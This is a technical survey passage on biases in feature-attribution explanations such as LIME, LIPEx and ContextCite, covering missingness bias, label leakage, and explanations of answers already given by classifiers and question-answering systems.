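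Some difference was inevitable, since a perturbation contains no new words and is usually much shorter than the original. The test cannot separate these two causes, and it does not establish that the difference spoils the explanations. Rahnama and Boström report that LIME's surrogate matched the classifier poorly, but that a larger difference went with a worse match only "in certain cases".

They suggest sampling real training texts near the instance instead, some of which could contain "thanks". In a later blog post, Rahnama also proposes using a decision tree as the surrogate. Changing the surrogate alone would not help with the invoice message, because a tree fitted to 16 identical scores would make no splits.

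### Unnatural inputs and missingness bias

Another drawback of deletion is that it produces texts unlike any in the training data. Deleting words from a customer's "please send the invoice" can leave "please the", which hardly anyone writes. A classifier trained on whole messages has not learned how to handle such fragments, so its outputs for them may be partly accidental. Missingness bias is the systematic distortion that occurs when a model responds to the gaps themselves as well as to the loss of information.

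*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates the problem with a classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To explain its output for "dreadful", a program might replace the word with a placeholder and see how far the score falls. But the placeholder never appeared alone in this training, so its score depends largely on things like the random numbers from which training started. If one training run gave the placeholder a score of 0.5 for "negative" and another gave it 0.8, a score of 0.9 for "dreadful" would produce an attribution of 0.4 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

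They then measured how much the method of removing words matters. They trained the language models BERT and RoBERTa, ten times each, on two tasks: judging the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, and deciding how one sentence relates logically to another. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words or word pieces, chosen at random, in five ways. For RoBERTa on the film reviews, cutting words out of the text, as LIME usually does, left the model up to 4.7 percentage points less accurate than blocking its attention to the same words. Both methods removed the same words, so the gap reflects how the model handles the removal.

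Training BERT on texts with words missing, as well as on complete ones, improved its accuracy on such texts by up to 22.9 points. Across six datasets, it lowered accuracy on complete texts by only 0.7 points on average. It also changed how good LIME's explanations appeared to be. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered confidence by an average of 52 points in ordinary models but only 36 in the retrained ones. This suggests that part of the original drop came from unfamiliar input rather than the words' importance.

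The most direct evidence of harm to LIME's attributions comes from images. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out parts of photographs and found that a standard image classifier's predictions shifted towards labels such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", apparently because of the pattern of black squares. They also ran LIME with eight different fill colours. The regions it ranked highest with one colour matched those it ranked highest with another hardly more often than random choices would. Removing the top-ranked regions changed the classifier's predictions about as quickly as removing random ones.

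A vision transformer avoided these problems because it can drop parts of an image entirely instead of painting over them. Jain and colleagues rightly remark that words, unlike objects in a photograph, are easy to remove, but Hase and colleagues' results show that a language model may still handle the remaining text badly. The effect is probably milder for text than for images, where the explanations were near-random, though the two studies measured it differently.

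Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure the bias by how far deletion shifts the mix of predicted classes:

bias = Σ q_c log(q_c / p_c), summed over the classes c.

Here p_c is the share of complete inputs for which the model predicts class c, and q_c is the same share for inputs with parts removed. If a model predicts "complaint" for 50% of complete messages but 80% of fragments, the bias is about 0.19. If the shares don't change, the bias is zero. The proposed remedy leaves the model unchanged and applies a simple linear correction to its outputs. The correction is fitted so that predictions on incomplete inputs better match those on complete ones. It reduced the bias in tests on medical images, tables and written exam questions, and improved LIME's explanations of brain scans.

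Such a correction would not change the explanation of the invoice message. The 16 identical scores would still be identical after it, and every word would still have a weight of zero. Missingness bias and the omission of absent words can each occur without the other. The "thanks" classifier gives every fragment of the message the same score as the whole, so it has no missingness bias there. Another classifier might use only words that are present and still respond erratically to fragments.

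Missingness bias distorts the weights of words in the text and can make an output look either more or less predictable than it was. Leaving out absent words tends to make the output look more certain than it was, so only this omission has much in common with hindsight bias.

### Preferences for certain words and positions

Attribution methods can also favour particular kinds of words or particular positions in a text. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested six methods, including LIME, for such preferences on BERT and a newer version called ModernBERT. They first created artificial texts of 20 tokens, such as random sequences of full stops and commas, and labelled them at random, so the models had nothing to learn and performed at about chance level. A method with no preference should therefore spread its top-ranked tokens evenly over positions and token types.

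LIME's position bias was between 0.15 and 0.24 for BERT and between 0.03 and 0.12 for ModernBERT, on a scale where 0 means an even spread and 1 means the greatest possible departure from it. The simplest gradient method, which scores tokens by how sensitive the output is to small changes in them, reached 0.66. ModernBERT showed less position bias than BERT on average but more bias towards particular tokens.

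These results are a reason for caution with attributions, but they are irrelevant to hindsight bias. Kamp and colleagues pooled the top-ranked tokens over all the texts, whatever the model had predicted. A method that favours the first word of a text regardless of the output is not adjusting its explanation to a known result.

In their second experiment, Kamp and colleagues trained the same models to detect whether a text describes a cause and its effect. Each text had three sentences, which were either all causal or all non-causal. The models were almost always right. For causal texts, LIME's top-ranked words for BERT were mostly causal verbs such as "produce" and "weaken". For non-causal texts, the six methods selected function words and punctuation more often, which they attribute to the lack of causal signals.

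This resembles the "thanks" example, but with real sentences. If a model predicts "not causal" because a text contains no word like "because" or "produce", a method that can score only the words present has to rank something else first. Kamp and colleagues always took the single highest-scoring token, so they could pick a comma even if its score was tiny. They do not report how much more often this happened with non-causal texts, or test whether adding "because" would have changed the predictions. The models may also have learned to recognise non-causal texts by other signs, such as their shorter sentences (18 words on average, compared with 25 in causal texts).

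## Explanations computed for an output already chosen

An explanation can also make an output look too certain by showing only the words that support the class the model picked.

### A barely positive review

Suppose a classifier labels restaurant reviews "positive" or "negative", and only three words in one review affect its output. In log-odds, where 0 means a probability of 50%, "excellent" adds 2, "slow" subtracts 1 and "overpriced" subtracts 0.8. The total is 0.2, so the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.2), or 0.55.

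An explanation that shows only "excellent" hides how close the decision was. A reader who knew the classifier's weights but saw only that word would calculate a 0.88 probability for "positive". If the program explained "negative" instead and showed only "slow" and "overpriced", the same reader would calculate a 0.86 probability for "negative".

Because the contributions add up here, leaving out only the words that count against a class can never make that class look less likely. If the program picks the class because the model predicted it, the result fits the definition of hindsight bias.

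### Label leakage

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call an attribution method "class-dependent" if its scores for the same input can change with the class it explains. LIME and SHAP both qualify. The paper's central concept, label leakage, concerns the true label in the data, which may differ from the model's prediction. Leakage occurs when a method that knows the true label selects features that predict it better, on average, than the whole input does:

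E[log F(y | x_S)] > E[log F(y | x)]

Here y is the true label, x is the input, x_S is the part the explanation shows, and F is the true probability. Part of an input can't contain more information than the whole, so the extra information must come from how the method chose that part.

Jethani and colleagues use a constructed example to prove that an explanation can make the true label look more likely than the whole input does. One feature, x₁, is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a second is always 0.5, and the probability that y = 1 is the average of the two. The method shows x₁ when its value makes the true label more likely, and otherwise shows the uninformative second feature. If x₁ is 0.2 and the true label is 1, the whole input gives that label a probability of 0.35, but the explanation omits x₁ and so raises the probability to 0.5. The method sometimes raises the true label's probability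 and never lowers it. The paper also gives a more realistic example, in which a patient with a 55% chance of returning to hospital might appear to have an 80% chance if the explanation drops "denies" from "pt denies chest pain".

Explaining the predicted class prevents this kind of leakage. The model computes its prediction from the input, so a selection based on the prediction depends only on the input and, on average, can't add information about the true label. But Jethani and colleagues argue that such an explanation can still make the predicted class look more likely than it is.

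Their proof uses two features, A and B, each either 0 or 1. A is 1 in 80% of cases, and B is 1 in 50% of cases. Class 1 is certain when A = 1 and B = 0, and has a probability of 0.5 otherwise, with two other classes sharing the rest. The model always predicts class 1. The explanation shows A when A is 1, and B when A is 0. If both features are 1, it shows A = 1, which on its own implies a probability of 0.75 for class 1, although the true probability is 0.5. If both are 0, it shows B = 0, which implies 0.9, although the true probability is again 0.5.

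This is weak evidence of hindsight bias, because an explanation that always showed A, whatever the model predicted, would also imply 0.75 when the truth was 0.5. It would offset that error by implying 0.75 when the truth was 1. Almost any incomplete explanation overstates some cases and understates others, so hindsight bias requires errors that consistently lean towards the known output. The case in which both features are 0 is stronger evidence, because the method shows B = 0 only when A is 0, so the implied 0.9 is always too high.

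### Distribution-aware explanations

Jethani and colleagues propose "distribution-aware" methods, which prefer features that preserve the probabilities of all the classes. They value a set of features S by

v(S) = −Σ p(c | x) log[ p(c | x) / p(c | x_S) ], summed over the classes c.

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the selected features give the same probabilities as the whole input. The results below are for the restaurant review if a hidden word contributes nothing.

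| Words shown | Implied probability of "positive" | Divergence from the full text |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| excellent | 0.88 | 0.339 |
| slow | 0.27 | 0.175 |
| overpriced | 0.31 | 0.123 |
| excellent, slow | 0.73 | 0.075 |
| excellent, overpriced | 0.77 | 0.115 |
| slow, overpriced | 0.14 | 0.455 |
| all three | 0.55 | 0 |

Showing only "excellent" gives a high divergence, as it should. But the single word with the lowest divergence is "overpriced", which points to the wrong class, and showing no words gives a lower divergence than showing any one or two. The review's probability of 0.55 comes from a balance among three words, which a shorter list can't convey.

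SHAP-KL, one of the two new methods in the paper, scores each word by how much adding it improves v(S), averaged over all possible orders of adding the words. For this review, "excellent" scores 0.058, "overpriced" −0.023 and "slow" −0.030. A program that showed only the top-scoring word would therefore still show "excellent" and imply 0.88. Jethani and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, no single ranking can guarantee the best set of features at every length.

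### The medical experiments

Jethani and colleagues compared seven class-dependent methods with three distribution-aware ones, the third of which was REAL-X, an earlier method that learns to select features. They used three medical tasks: detecting a fault in the heart's electrical conduction from electrocardiograms, grading diabetic eye disease from retinal images, and predicting readmission within 30 days from discharge summaries. For each input, they revealed the highest-scoring features first and gradually added the rest. At each stage, an evaluator model trained to handle inputs with random parts missing estimated the probability of the true label.

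When they explained the true label, many of the class-dependent methods gave the evaluator better results with a subset of the features than with the full input, on all three tasks. This could be label leakage, or the evaluator could be better at predicting from partial inputs. SHAP-KL and its faster version, FastSHAP-KL, cannot leak the label on average, yet each slightly exceeded the full-input result on one task. Because they exceeded it by less than the class-dependent methods did, Jethani and colleagues conclude that leakage was the main cause of the class-dependent methods' better results.

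In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (2024), Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath instead cite the retinal results as an example of evaluator error. This is plausible because about three-quarters of the original retinal images were normal, while the test set had equal numbers of each grade. An evaluator that learned from the original mix would probably give inaccurate probabilities on the test set.

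In the comparison most relevant to ordinary use, the class-dependent methods explain the predicted class. The table gives the average log-probability of the true label across all stages for five of the ten methods, so numbers closer to zero are better.

| Method | Electrocardiograms | Retinal images | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (class-dependent) | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
| SHAP-S (class-dependent) | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
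| SHAP-KL (distribution-aware) | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| FastSHAP-KL (distribution-aware) | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| REAL-X (distribution-aware) | −0.068 | −1.879 | training failed |

A distribution-aware method came first on electrocardiograms and retinal images. On text, LIME tied for first with SHAP-S, a version of SHAP that uses the evaluator instead of the original model. The differences on text are small, and the 95% confidence intervals for LIME and SHAP-KL overlap. Random guessing would score −0.693 on the discharge summaries and −1.609 on the retinal images, so LIME's retinal result is hardly better than guessing, and REAL-X's is worse.

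SHAP-S and SHAP-KL give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in whether they score one class or the whole distribution. On CIFAR-10, a set of everyday images in ten classes, SHAP-KL did better, at −1.008 against −1.461 for SHAP-S. This is good evidence that accounting for all the classes can help when there are many of them.

All these scores concern the probability of the true label. They don't directly measure how often an explanation made the predicted class look more likely than the model's estimate, which is the question for hindsight bias. Jethani and colleagues also didn't test human readers. They recommend distribution-aware methods over those that use the true label, but say it is unclear whether distribution-aware methods or explanations of the predicted class are preferable.

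### Selections that carry a message

Later work has examined a related problem, in which the choice of features itself reveals the label. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes an extreme case, in which a program selects a full stop from every text it considers positive and a comma from every text it considers negative. A second program could recover every label from the punctuation, though the punctuation is no evidence of sentiment. To detect such codes, *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), an earlier paper by Jethani and others, introduced the kind of evaluator that the medical experiments used. This evaluator is trained on random selections, so it never learns them.

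Puli and colleagues call an explanation "encoding" if the choice of features carries information about the label beyond what their values provide. The example with A and B fits. Given only B = 0, the probability of class 1 is 0.9, but someone who knew that the method shows B only when A is 0 would correct this to 0.5.

Distribution-aware methods can encode too. Puli and colleagues tested REAL-X on simulated data in which one feature, the switch, decided which of two others determined the label. When REAL-X could select only one feature, it selected the one that determined the label and left out the switch on at least 80% of inputs, so users would see a relevant feature but not why it was relevant. In a similar test on images of cats and dogs, it did this for every image in the dataset.

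They found the same pattern in a language model, Llama 3. Each review gave one adjective for the writer's day and one for a film, then ended with either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". They told Llama 3 to judge the sentiment about the film and select all the words it had based that judgment on. On more than 70% of the reviews, it selected the correct adjective but left out the closing sentence that determined which adjective applied.

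*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) addresses a problem in systems that train a selector and a predictor together. For example, temperature might decide whether a café's profit depends on hot or iced drinks. The selector can replace the temperature with zero on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that zero means "warm". The system then uses the temperature while reporting it as unimportant. Ellinson and colleagues replace unselected values with random draws from the data instead of a fixed zero. This makes it much harder for the predictor to learn such a code, and they found no leakage in their experiments.

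LIME can't develop such a code, because it explains a finished model and doesn't train a predictor on its selections. Random replacement wouldn't stop it from showing only "excellent", either. Puli and colleagues leave it to future work to extend their definition to explanations with access to the true label.

### LIME's weights sum to zero across classes

How far Jethani and colleagues' argument applies to LIME depends on where LIME uses the known output. LIME does not use it in sampling, because neither the random deletions nor the closeness weights depend on the prediction.

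Nor does the output affect the weights, if LIME fits every class to the same perturbations and keeps all the words. This result does not come from Jethani and colleagues, but it follows in a few steps from Mardaoui and Garreau's finding that LIME's explanations are linear in the model's output. Let y_c be the list of probabilities that the model gives to class c on the perturbations, and w_c the list of word weights that LIME fits to them. Then

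w_c = A y_c,

where the matrix A depends only on the masks and the closeness weights, and so is the same for every class. Adding up the classes gives

Σ w_c = A Σ y_c = A · (1, 1, …, 1).

The last step holds because the class probabilities for each perturbation sum to one. The right-hand side therefore lists the weights LIME would fit to a model that always outputs 1. The best fit to such a model has an intercept of 1 and a weight of zero for every word, so each word's weights sum to zero across the classes. The ridge penalty does not change this as long as it does not apply to the intercept.

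In the earlier news article example, "minister" had a weight of −0.2 for sport, so its weights for politics and business must sum to +0.2. They could be 0.3 and −0.1, or 0.05 and 0.15. Learning that the model chose sport only determines which of the three lists of weights the user sees, and doesn't change the weights themselves.

The choice of which words to show can also introduce hindsight bias. LIME normally selects a limited number of words separately for each class. Zhu, Cangelosi and colleagues (2023) note in *LIPEx* that explaining every class in turn may therefore still not give a word's weight for every class. When the lists contain different words, a word's weights across the classes need not sum to zero.

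For the restaurant review, an equally weighted fit to all eight versions of the text gives "excellent" a coefficient of 0.43, "slow" −0.19 and "overpriced" −0.15. A user who asks for three words sees the evidence on both sides, but one who asks for a single word sees only "excellent". The one-word surrogate gives the full review a probability of 0.73, well above the model's 0.55. Showing both probabilities would at least warn the user that the explanation had left something out.

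LIME can make the predicted class look more likely than the model judged it, but it doesn't always do so, because it can also select words that count against the class. Suppose a review has weights of −1 for "slow" and +0.6 each for "tasty" and "friendly". The model gives "positive" a probability of 0.55, but the strongest word, "slow", implies 0.27 on its own. Jethani and colleagues' tests ranked features from the most positive score to the most negative, so words that counted against the class came last. A display that highlights only supporting words also favors the predicted class, but LIME's usual list does so less because it includes weights of both signs. The risk depends largely on how many words the program shows and whether it includes the negative ones.

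Explaining a single class is sometimes the right choice. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which molecules stop a bacterium from growing. A chemist who wants to know what makes that outcome more likely can choose to explain that class for every molecule before seeing the model's predictions.

### LIPEx

LIPEx explains the probabilities of all the classes at once. Its surrogate is

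g(z) = softmax(Wz),

where z is the mask and W is a table with a row for each class and a column for each selected word. The softmax function turns the row totals into probabilities that sum to one. Zhu and colleagues fit W by minimising the squared Hellinger distance between the surrogate's probabilities q and the model's probabilities p, averaged over the perturbations:

H² = ½ Σ (√p_c − √q_c)², summed over the classes c.

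They also add a penalty on large weights. They choose the words by running LIME's usual selection procedure for each class and combining the top five from each. Every selected word then has a weight for every class. This avoids a problem that *LIMEtree* describes, in which separate surrogate trees may split on different features for different classes and so give competing explanations.

For the restaurant review, LIPEx could recover the classifier's rule almost exactly. "Excellent" would have weights of about +1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", "slow" −0.5 and +0.5, and "overpriced" −0.4 and +0.4. Subtracting the "negative" row from the "positive" row gives the original weights of 2, −1 and −0.8.

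Zhu and colleagues tested LIPEx on text with BERT, using 20 Newsgroups (messages on 20 topics) and Emotion (short texts labelled by feeling). The surrogate's probabilities were very close to the model's on most of 500 test instances chosen at random from text and image tasks. They then removed the words that each method ranked highest and counted how often BERT's predicted class changed.

| Dataset | Words removed | LIPEx | LIME |
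|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 1 | 78% | 78% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 5 | 92% | 90% |
| Emotion | 1 | 66% | 64% |
| Emotion | 5 | 80% | 75% |

LIPEx did slightly better overall, but with only 100 texts in each of three rounds, most of the differences are within the variation between rounds. More distinctively, LIPEx could often predict BERT's new class. After LIPEx's top word was removed, its surrogate picked the same class as BERT on 90% of newsgroup messages and 89% of Emotion texts. With five words removed, the figures fell to 70% and 74%. This is useful evidence about rival classes, which an explanation of only the predicted class can't provide.

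LIPEx was also faster than running LIME for every class, taking 41 seconds instead of 113 on an average newsgroup message. It used 1,000 perturbations to LIME's 5,000. When LIME was cut to 1,000 perturbations, the share of newsgroup predictions that changed after removing one word fell from 78% to 73%.

LIPEx's formula has no intercept, so any text without the selected words gets equal probabilities for all classes. The complaint classifier scores "please send the invoice" at 0.9 whichever words remain, so LIME gives every word a weight of zero. LIPEx would have to give the words positive weights for "complaint", though none of them affects the score. Those weights would be invented reasons for a known output, a more serious fault than any in LIME's explanation of this message.

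The closeness weight also looks wrong as printed. It is one minus the cosine similarity between the perturbation's mask and the full text's mask, so the weight is zero for the full text and rises as words are removed, whereas LIME's weight is highest for the full text and falls as words are removed. This may be a mistake in the paper and not in the software.

With two classes, the second row of the table adds nothing because it mirrors the first. But a table for 20 classes, with five words from each, can reach 100 columns and 2,000 numbers. Jethani and colleagues doubt that users could realistically combine separate explanations for every class, and a table that large would be similarly hard to use. If a program shows only the top row and its largest entries, the original problem returns.

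Neither LIPEx nor a distribution-aware method that only removes words can give weight to words that are absent from the text. The removal itself can also distort the explanations from both. Sridhar and colleagues show that hiding unimportant regions of a brain scan can push a classifier towards "healthy" while the tumour is still visible. LIPEx would reproduce that shift across all the classes. A reader who sees the prediction beside a complete table may still overestimate how easily they would have guessed the prediction.

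## Question answering: explaining an answer already given

A question-answering system may have thousands or even millions of possible answers. When a classifier has only two labels, explaining one also explains the other. But if a question-answering system answers "Egypt", explaining that answer reveals little about "Canaan" or the other names it could have given. The known answer determines which of the many possible explanations the reader sees.

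Many systems answer from a collection of facts or documents, and the explanation scores those instead of single words. An absent feature can then be a whole fact the system never received.

### LIME over a set of facts

In *Interpretable Question Answering on Knowledge Bases and Text*, Sydorova, Poerner and Roth (2019) applied LIME to TextKBQA, a system that fills in the blank in sentences such as "Chicago is the third most populous city in ___". TextKBQA draws on 8 million facts from the database Freebase and 300,000 sentences from the web. Each database fact links two entities (people, places or things) by a relation, as in "Jacob, spouse, Leah".

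For each question, TextKBQA collects the facts that share an entity with it and compares the question with these facts in three rounds of attention. It then scores every entity in its vocabulary and answers with the highest-scoring one. The dataset contains 1.8 million entities.

Sydorova and colleagues treated each fact as LIME treats a word. They made 1,000 perturbations for each question, keeping each fact with probability 0.5, and recorded the original answer's score each time. They then fitted a linear surrogate by ordinary least squares.

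They left out LIME's closeness weights because they sampled only from the facts collected for the question, not from the whole database. This is a weak reason, since LIME for text also samples only from the words present and still uses closeness weights. Without the weights, the surrogate describes how the system behaves with about half its facts, which may not be how it behaves with all of them.

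The second method was leave-one-out deletion, which they call input perturbation. The relevance of a fact f is

[s(F) − s(F without f)] / s(F),

where F is the full set of facts and s is the score of the answer that the system gave when it had all of them. If removing a fact lowers the score from 10 to 8, its relevance is 0.2. The third method simply ranked the facts by the system's own attention weights.

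LIME and deletion both explain s, a raw score rather than a probability, which can mislead when there are many possible answers. Suppose "Egypt" scores 10 and "Canaan" 9, and removing one fact lowers "Egypt" to 8 and "Canaan" to 5. The fact has a relevance of 0.2 for "Egypt", yet removing it widens the lead of "Egypt" from 1 to 3. A fact can even raise the raw score of every answer, whereas it can't raise the probability of every answer.

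### The fake-facts test

It is hard to know which facts a system relied on, so Sydorova and colleagues added some that it should not have relied on. They took the facts for an unrelated question and replaced their subjects with entities from the question being explained. For a question about an actor playing a Wall Street serial killer, they replaced "Judea" with "Wall Street" in a sentence about Herod dividing Judea into four kingdoms. They also checked that TextKBQA could not find the correct answer from the fake facts alone.

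The system then answered each question using a mix of the real and fake facts. An explanation method scored a hit if it ranked a real fact highest. The test used the 2,661 of 9,309 questions that the system answered correctly from this mix.

| Method | Hits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out deletion | 2,570 | 0.97 |
| LIME | 2,271 | 0.85 |
| Attention, last round | 2,116 | 0.80 |
| Attention, average of three rounds | 2,081 | 0.78 |
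| Attention, first round | 1,849 | 0.69 |
| Random choice | 1,458 | 0.55 |

This is good evidence that deletion rarely identifies an irrelevant fake fact as the main reason. But the test is lenient, because any real fact counts as a hit, even one that had nothing to do with the answer.

LIME may have done worse because it had too few perturbations. It used 1,000, while some questions had up to 5,500 facts. When there are more facts than perturbations, least squares has no unique solution, because many different sets of weights fit the scores equally well. Sydorova and colleagues did not tune the number of perturbations, and they suggest that LIME may not have explored the larger fact sets enough.

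### The human study

Sydorova and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people recognise the better of two systems. They trained a weaker version of TextKBQA, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 23, compared with 40 for the original. They chose questions that both versions answered the same way, correctly or not. Participants saw the question, the answer and two lists of five facts, one from each version, and judged which list explained the answer better. The 25 participants, all computer science students, researchers or IT professionals, completed 600 tasks, 200 for each method.

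A vote scored 1 if it definitely favoured the better version, 0.75 if it somewhat favoured it, 0.5 if the participant found it difficult to say, and 0.25 or 0 if it favoured the weaker version.

| Method | Favoured better version | Difficult to say | Favoured weaker version | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out deletion | 16.5% | 73.0% | 10.5% | 0.524 |
| LIME | 23.5% | 47.5% | 29.0% | 0.476 |
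| Average attention | 19.5% | 31.0% | 49.5% | 0.386 |

Sydorova and colleagues have thin evidence for their conclusion that deletion enabled participants to identify the better system. In 120 of the 200 deletion tasks, the lists for both versions were identical, so participants had nothing to compare. Those who expressed a preference split 33 to 21, which could easily arise by chance. The difference between deletion and LIME was not statistically significant either (p = 0.07). The result for attention is clearer, since its explanations led people towards the worse system.

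### Where the known answer enters

Applying the term "hindsight bias" to the study by Sydorova and colleagues is an interpretation, since they do not use it. The known answer first influences the explanations through the methods, which score every fact by its effect on the answer the system gave.

The fake-facts test also counts only questions that were answered correctly. Excluding wrong answers is reasonable, because a fake fact might really have caused one, and a method that ranked that fact first would then be right. But this removes 71% of the questions, including all those on which a user would most need to find out what went wrong. The accuracy of 0.97 may not hold for the excluded questions.

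Hindsight bias in the psychological sense is most likely to occur in the human study. One task asked participants to explain the answer "Egypt" to "And Jacob came into ___". Four of the five facts in one list mentioned Egypt, while the other list was mostly about Jacob's wives and burial place. The first list looks better to someone who already knows the answer, whether or not its facts determined the system's choice. Fischhoff's students likewise rated a fact as more relevant when it fitted the ending they had read.

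The study can't show whether this happened, because every participant saw the answer. In a forward-prediction version, participants would have filled in the blank from the facts without seeing the answer.

### A fact that the search missed

Perturbing only the facts already collected also leaves out missing facts that would have changed the answer. Suppose an office assistant has found two facts, "The board meets in Room 4" and "Room 4 has a projector". Asked where the board meets on Monday, it gives "Room 4" a probability of 0.9. Removing the first fact lowers this to 0.1, and removing the second changes nothing. LIME therefore gives the first fact a weight of 0.8 and the second a weight of zero.

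The company's files also contain the message "Monday's board meeting has moved to Room 9", but the search missed it. If the assistant had received this message, the probability of "Room 4" would have fallen to 0.05. No perturbation contains the message, so the explanation gives it no weight, and the answer appears to have solid support.

This is the same omission as with "thanks" in the complaint example, but it can be more serious. The customer chose not to write "thanks", so its absence is part of the message. The room change is missing because the search failed to find it, and the explanation makes that failure harder to notice.

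### Predicting the effect of realistic changes

Attributions may still give an indirect warning about missing text. *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (Ye, Nair and Durrett, 2021) tested whether an explanation of one answer can be used to predict what the model will do when the text changes realistically.

In one example, the question asked what government position was held by a woman described in a long clause. The model answered correctly, but its attributions suggested that it had mostly matched the words "what government position" and made little use of the description. When Ye and colleagues added a sentence saying that Hillary Clinton had served as secretary of state, the model changed its answer to that position, although the question was about someone else.

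They repeated this with 50 such "bridge" questions, which require combining two pieces of information, and wrote two misleading sentences for each. They predicted the model would be vulnerable if the main part of the question received a large share of the question's attribution and the description received little.

Another 50 questions asked whether two things shared a property, such as two people's nationality. They changed the property in the text and predicted that the answer would change when the original property words had high attributions. A third test used misleading sentences from an earlier study with 276 questions from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The table shows how often the predictions were right.

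| Basis of the prediction | Yes-no questions | Bridge questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicting the commoner result | 52.0% | 56.0% | 52.1% |
| Model's confidence in its answer | 64.0% | 66.0% | 58.3% |
| LIME | 72.0% | 74.0% | 67.7% |
| SHAP | 72.0% | 76.0% | 65.9% |
| Layer-wise attention attribution | 84.0% | 78.0% | 70.0% |

The last method, which Ye and colleagues developed, scores pairs of words by how much the model's attention between them affects the output. Unlike LIME, it needs access to the model's internals.

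LIME's results on bridge questions are encouraging because they show that weights for words in the text can help predict the effect of a sentence that is not in it. But the researchers had to know what kind of sentence to worry about and which words to check. They also chose the threshold that gave each method its best accuracy on the same examples they tested it on, so all the results look somewhat better than they would on new ones. There were only 50 bridge questions, so the four-point gap between LIME and the best method amounts to two questions.

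Another of their examples shows how a plausible explanation can mislead. A model correctly answered "yes" when asked whether two films were both documentaries, and two attribution methods (neither of them LIME) highlighted the word "documentary" in each film's description. The model still answered "yes" when Ye and colleagues changed either or both of these words to "romance", although the highlights would naturally lead a reader to assume that it had compared the two descriptions.

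### QUACKIE

*QUACKIE* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) tests explanations on a task that itself determines the right explanation. The model reads a passage and decides whether it contains the answer to a question. If the passage contains the answer, the most important sentence should be the one with the answer. The researchers checked this on SQuAD by removing that sentence, which lowered the probability of "answerable" by 0.70 for one model and 0.62 for another. Removing all the other sentences instead lowered it by 0.04 and 0.03.

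LIME scored the words, and the researchers added up the scores within each sentence. With 100 perturbations, it ranked the right sentence first for 70% of passages with the first model and 58% with the second. Random choice was right about 25% of the time. The simplest gradient method reached 91% and 75%.

LIME was at a disadvantage here because it used only 100 perturbations. Its usual 5,000 would have taken an estimated 200 days on a single graphics processor. With ten perturbations, its accuracy had been only 38% for both models, so it would probably have improved further with more than 100.

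QUACKIE also leaves out the cases in which absence matters most, where the model rightly decides that a passage does not contain the answer. It scores an explanation only when the passage contains the answer and the model recognises this. Rychener and colleagues exclude the cases without an answer because the reason for the model's decision is a missing sentence, so no sentence in the passage can be the correct explanation. LIME would still produce a list of weighted words for these cases.

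### Language models that answer from documents

Many question-answering systems now use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. LIME is harder to apply to these systems. *RoPE-LIME* (2026), which presents a variant of the method, explains that the number of possible outputs is unlimited and that generating a new one for each perturbation takes a lot of computation.

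The usual solution is to fix the answer in advance. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapted LIME in this way. Their method removes random sentences from the documents and computes

f(v) = p(R | C_v, Q),

where Q is the question, R is the response that the model has already written, and C_v is what remains of the documents under mask v. It converts these probabilities to log-odds and fits a linear surrogate with Lasso. Like Sydorova and colleagues' version of LIME, ContextCite keeps each sentence with probability 0.5 and uses no closeness weights. But Lasso lets it work with fewer perturbations than sentences, provided that only a few sentences matter. In one example, it used 32 perturbations for 98 sentences.

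Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, also keep the original answer when they remove documents. At each step they give the model the preceding part of that answer instead of letting it write its own. This makes the outputs comparable but hides what the model would otherwise have written. Without the fact about Room 4, the office assistant might have said "I don't know" or named another room, and a method that measures only the probability of "Room 4" cannot show which.

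Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026), in *XGRAG*, instead let the model write a new answer after each change. Their method removes entities or relations from a network of facts, much as Sydorova and colleagues removed facts from TextKBQA. It scores the importance of each part as one minus the similarity between the new answer and the original.

However, XGRAG's evaluation still depends on the known answer. A part of the network counts as relevant if its text resembles the model's original answer. If the answer is "They set off to wash clothes", the entity "Clothes" is likely to count as relevant even if the model didn't use it. By this standard, XGRAG's explanations were 14.81% better than those of an earlier method that removes text. Because the score depends partly on resemblance to the answer, this improvement is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful.

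### Answers from memory

A language model may also have learned the answer during training. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected their kind of method to reveal this, because it would then attribute the answer to no part of the documents.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether attributions can distinguish answers that come from the documents from those that come from the model's memory. They replaced a number or date in the documents with a false one and asked the question again. They classed the original answer as coming from the documents if the model now gave the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original value. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers they could classify came from memory.

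Each method's score is how often it ranked a random answer from memory above a random answer from the documents, so guessing would score 0.5. ContextCite scored 0.507 on the one model it was tested with, and leave-one-out deletion scored between 0.541 and 0.667 across all six models. Measuring how much the documents changed the model's prediction at the disputed number worked better, with an average score of 0.79.

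Abbas and colleagues argue that deleting a document does not show whether the answer came from it. Deletion removes the document's support for every possible value at once, and the model may still produce the same value from other documents or from memory. The probability of the answer can therefore fall only slightly even when the answer came from the deleted document.

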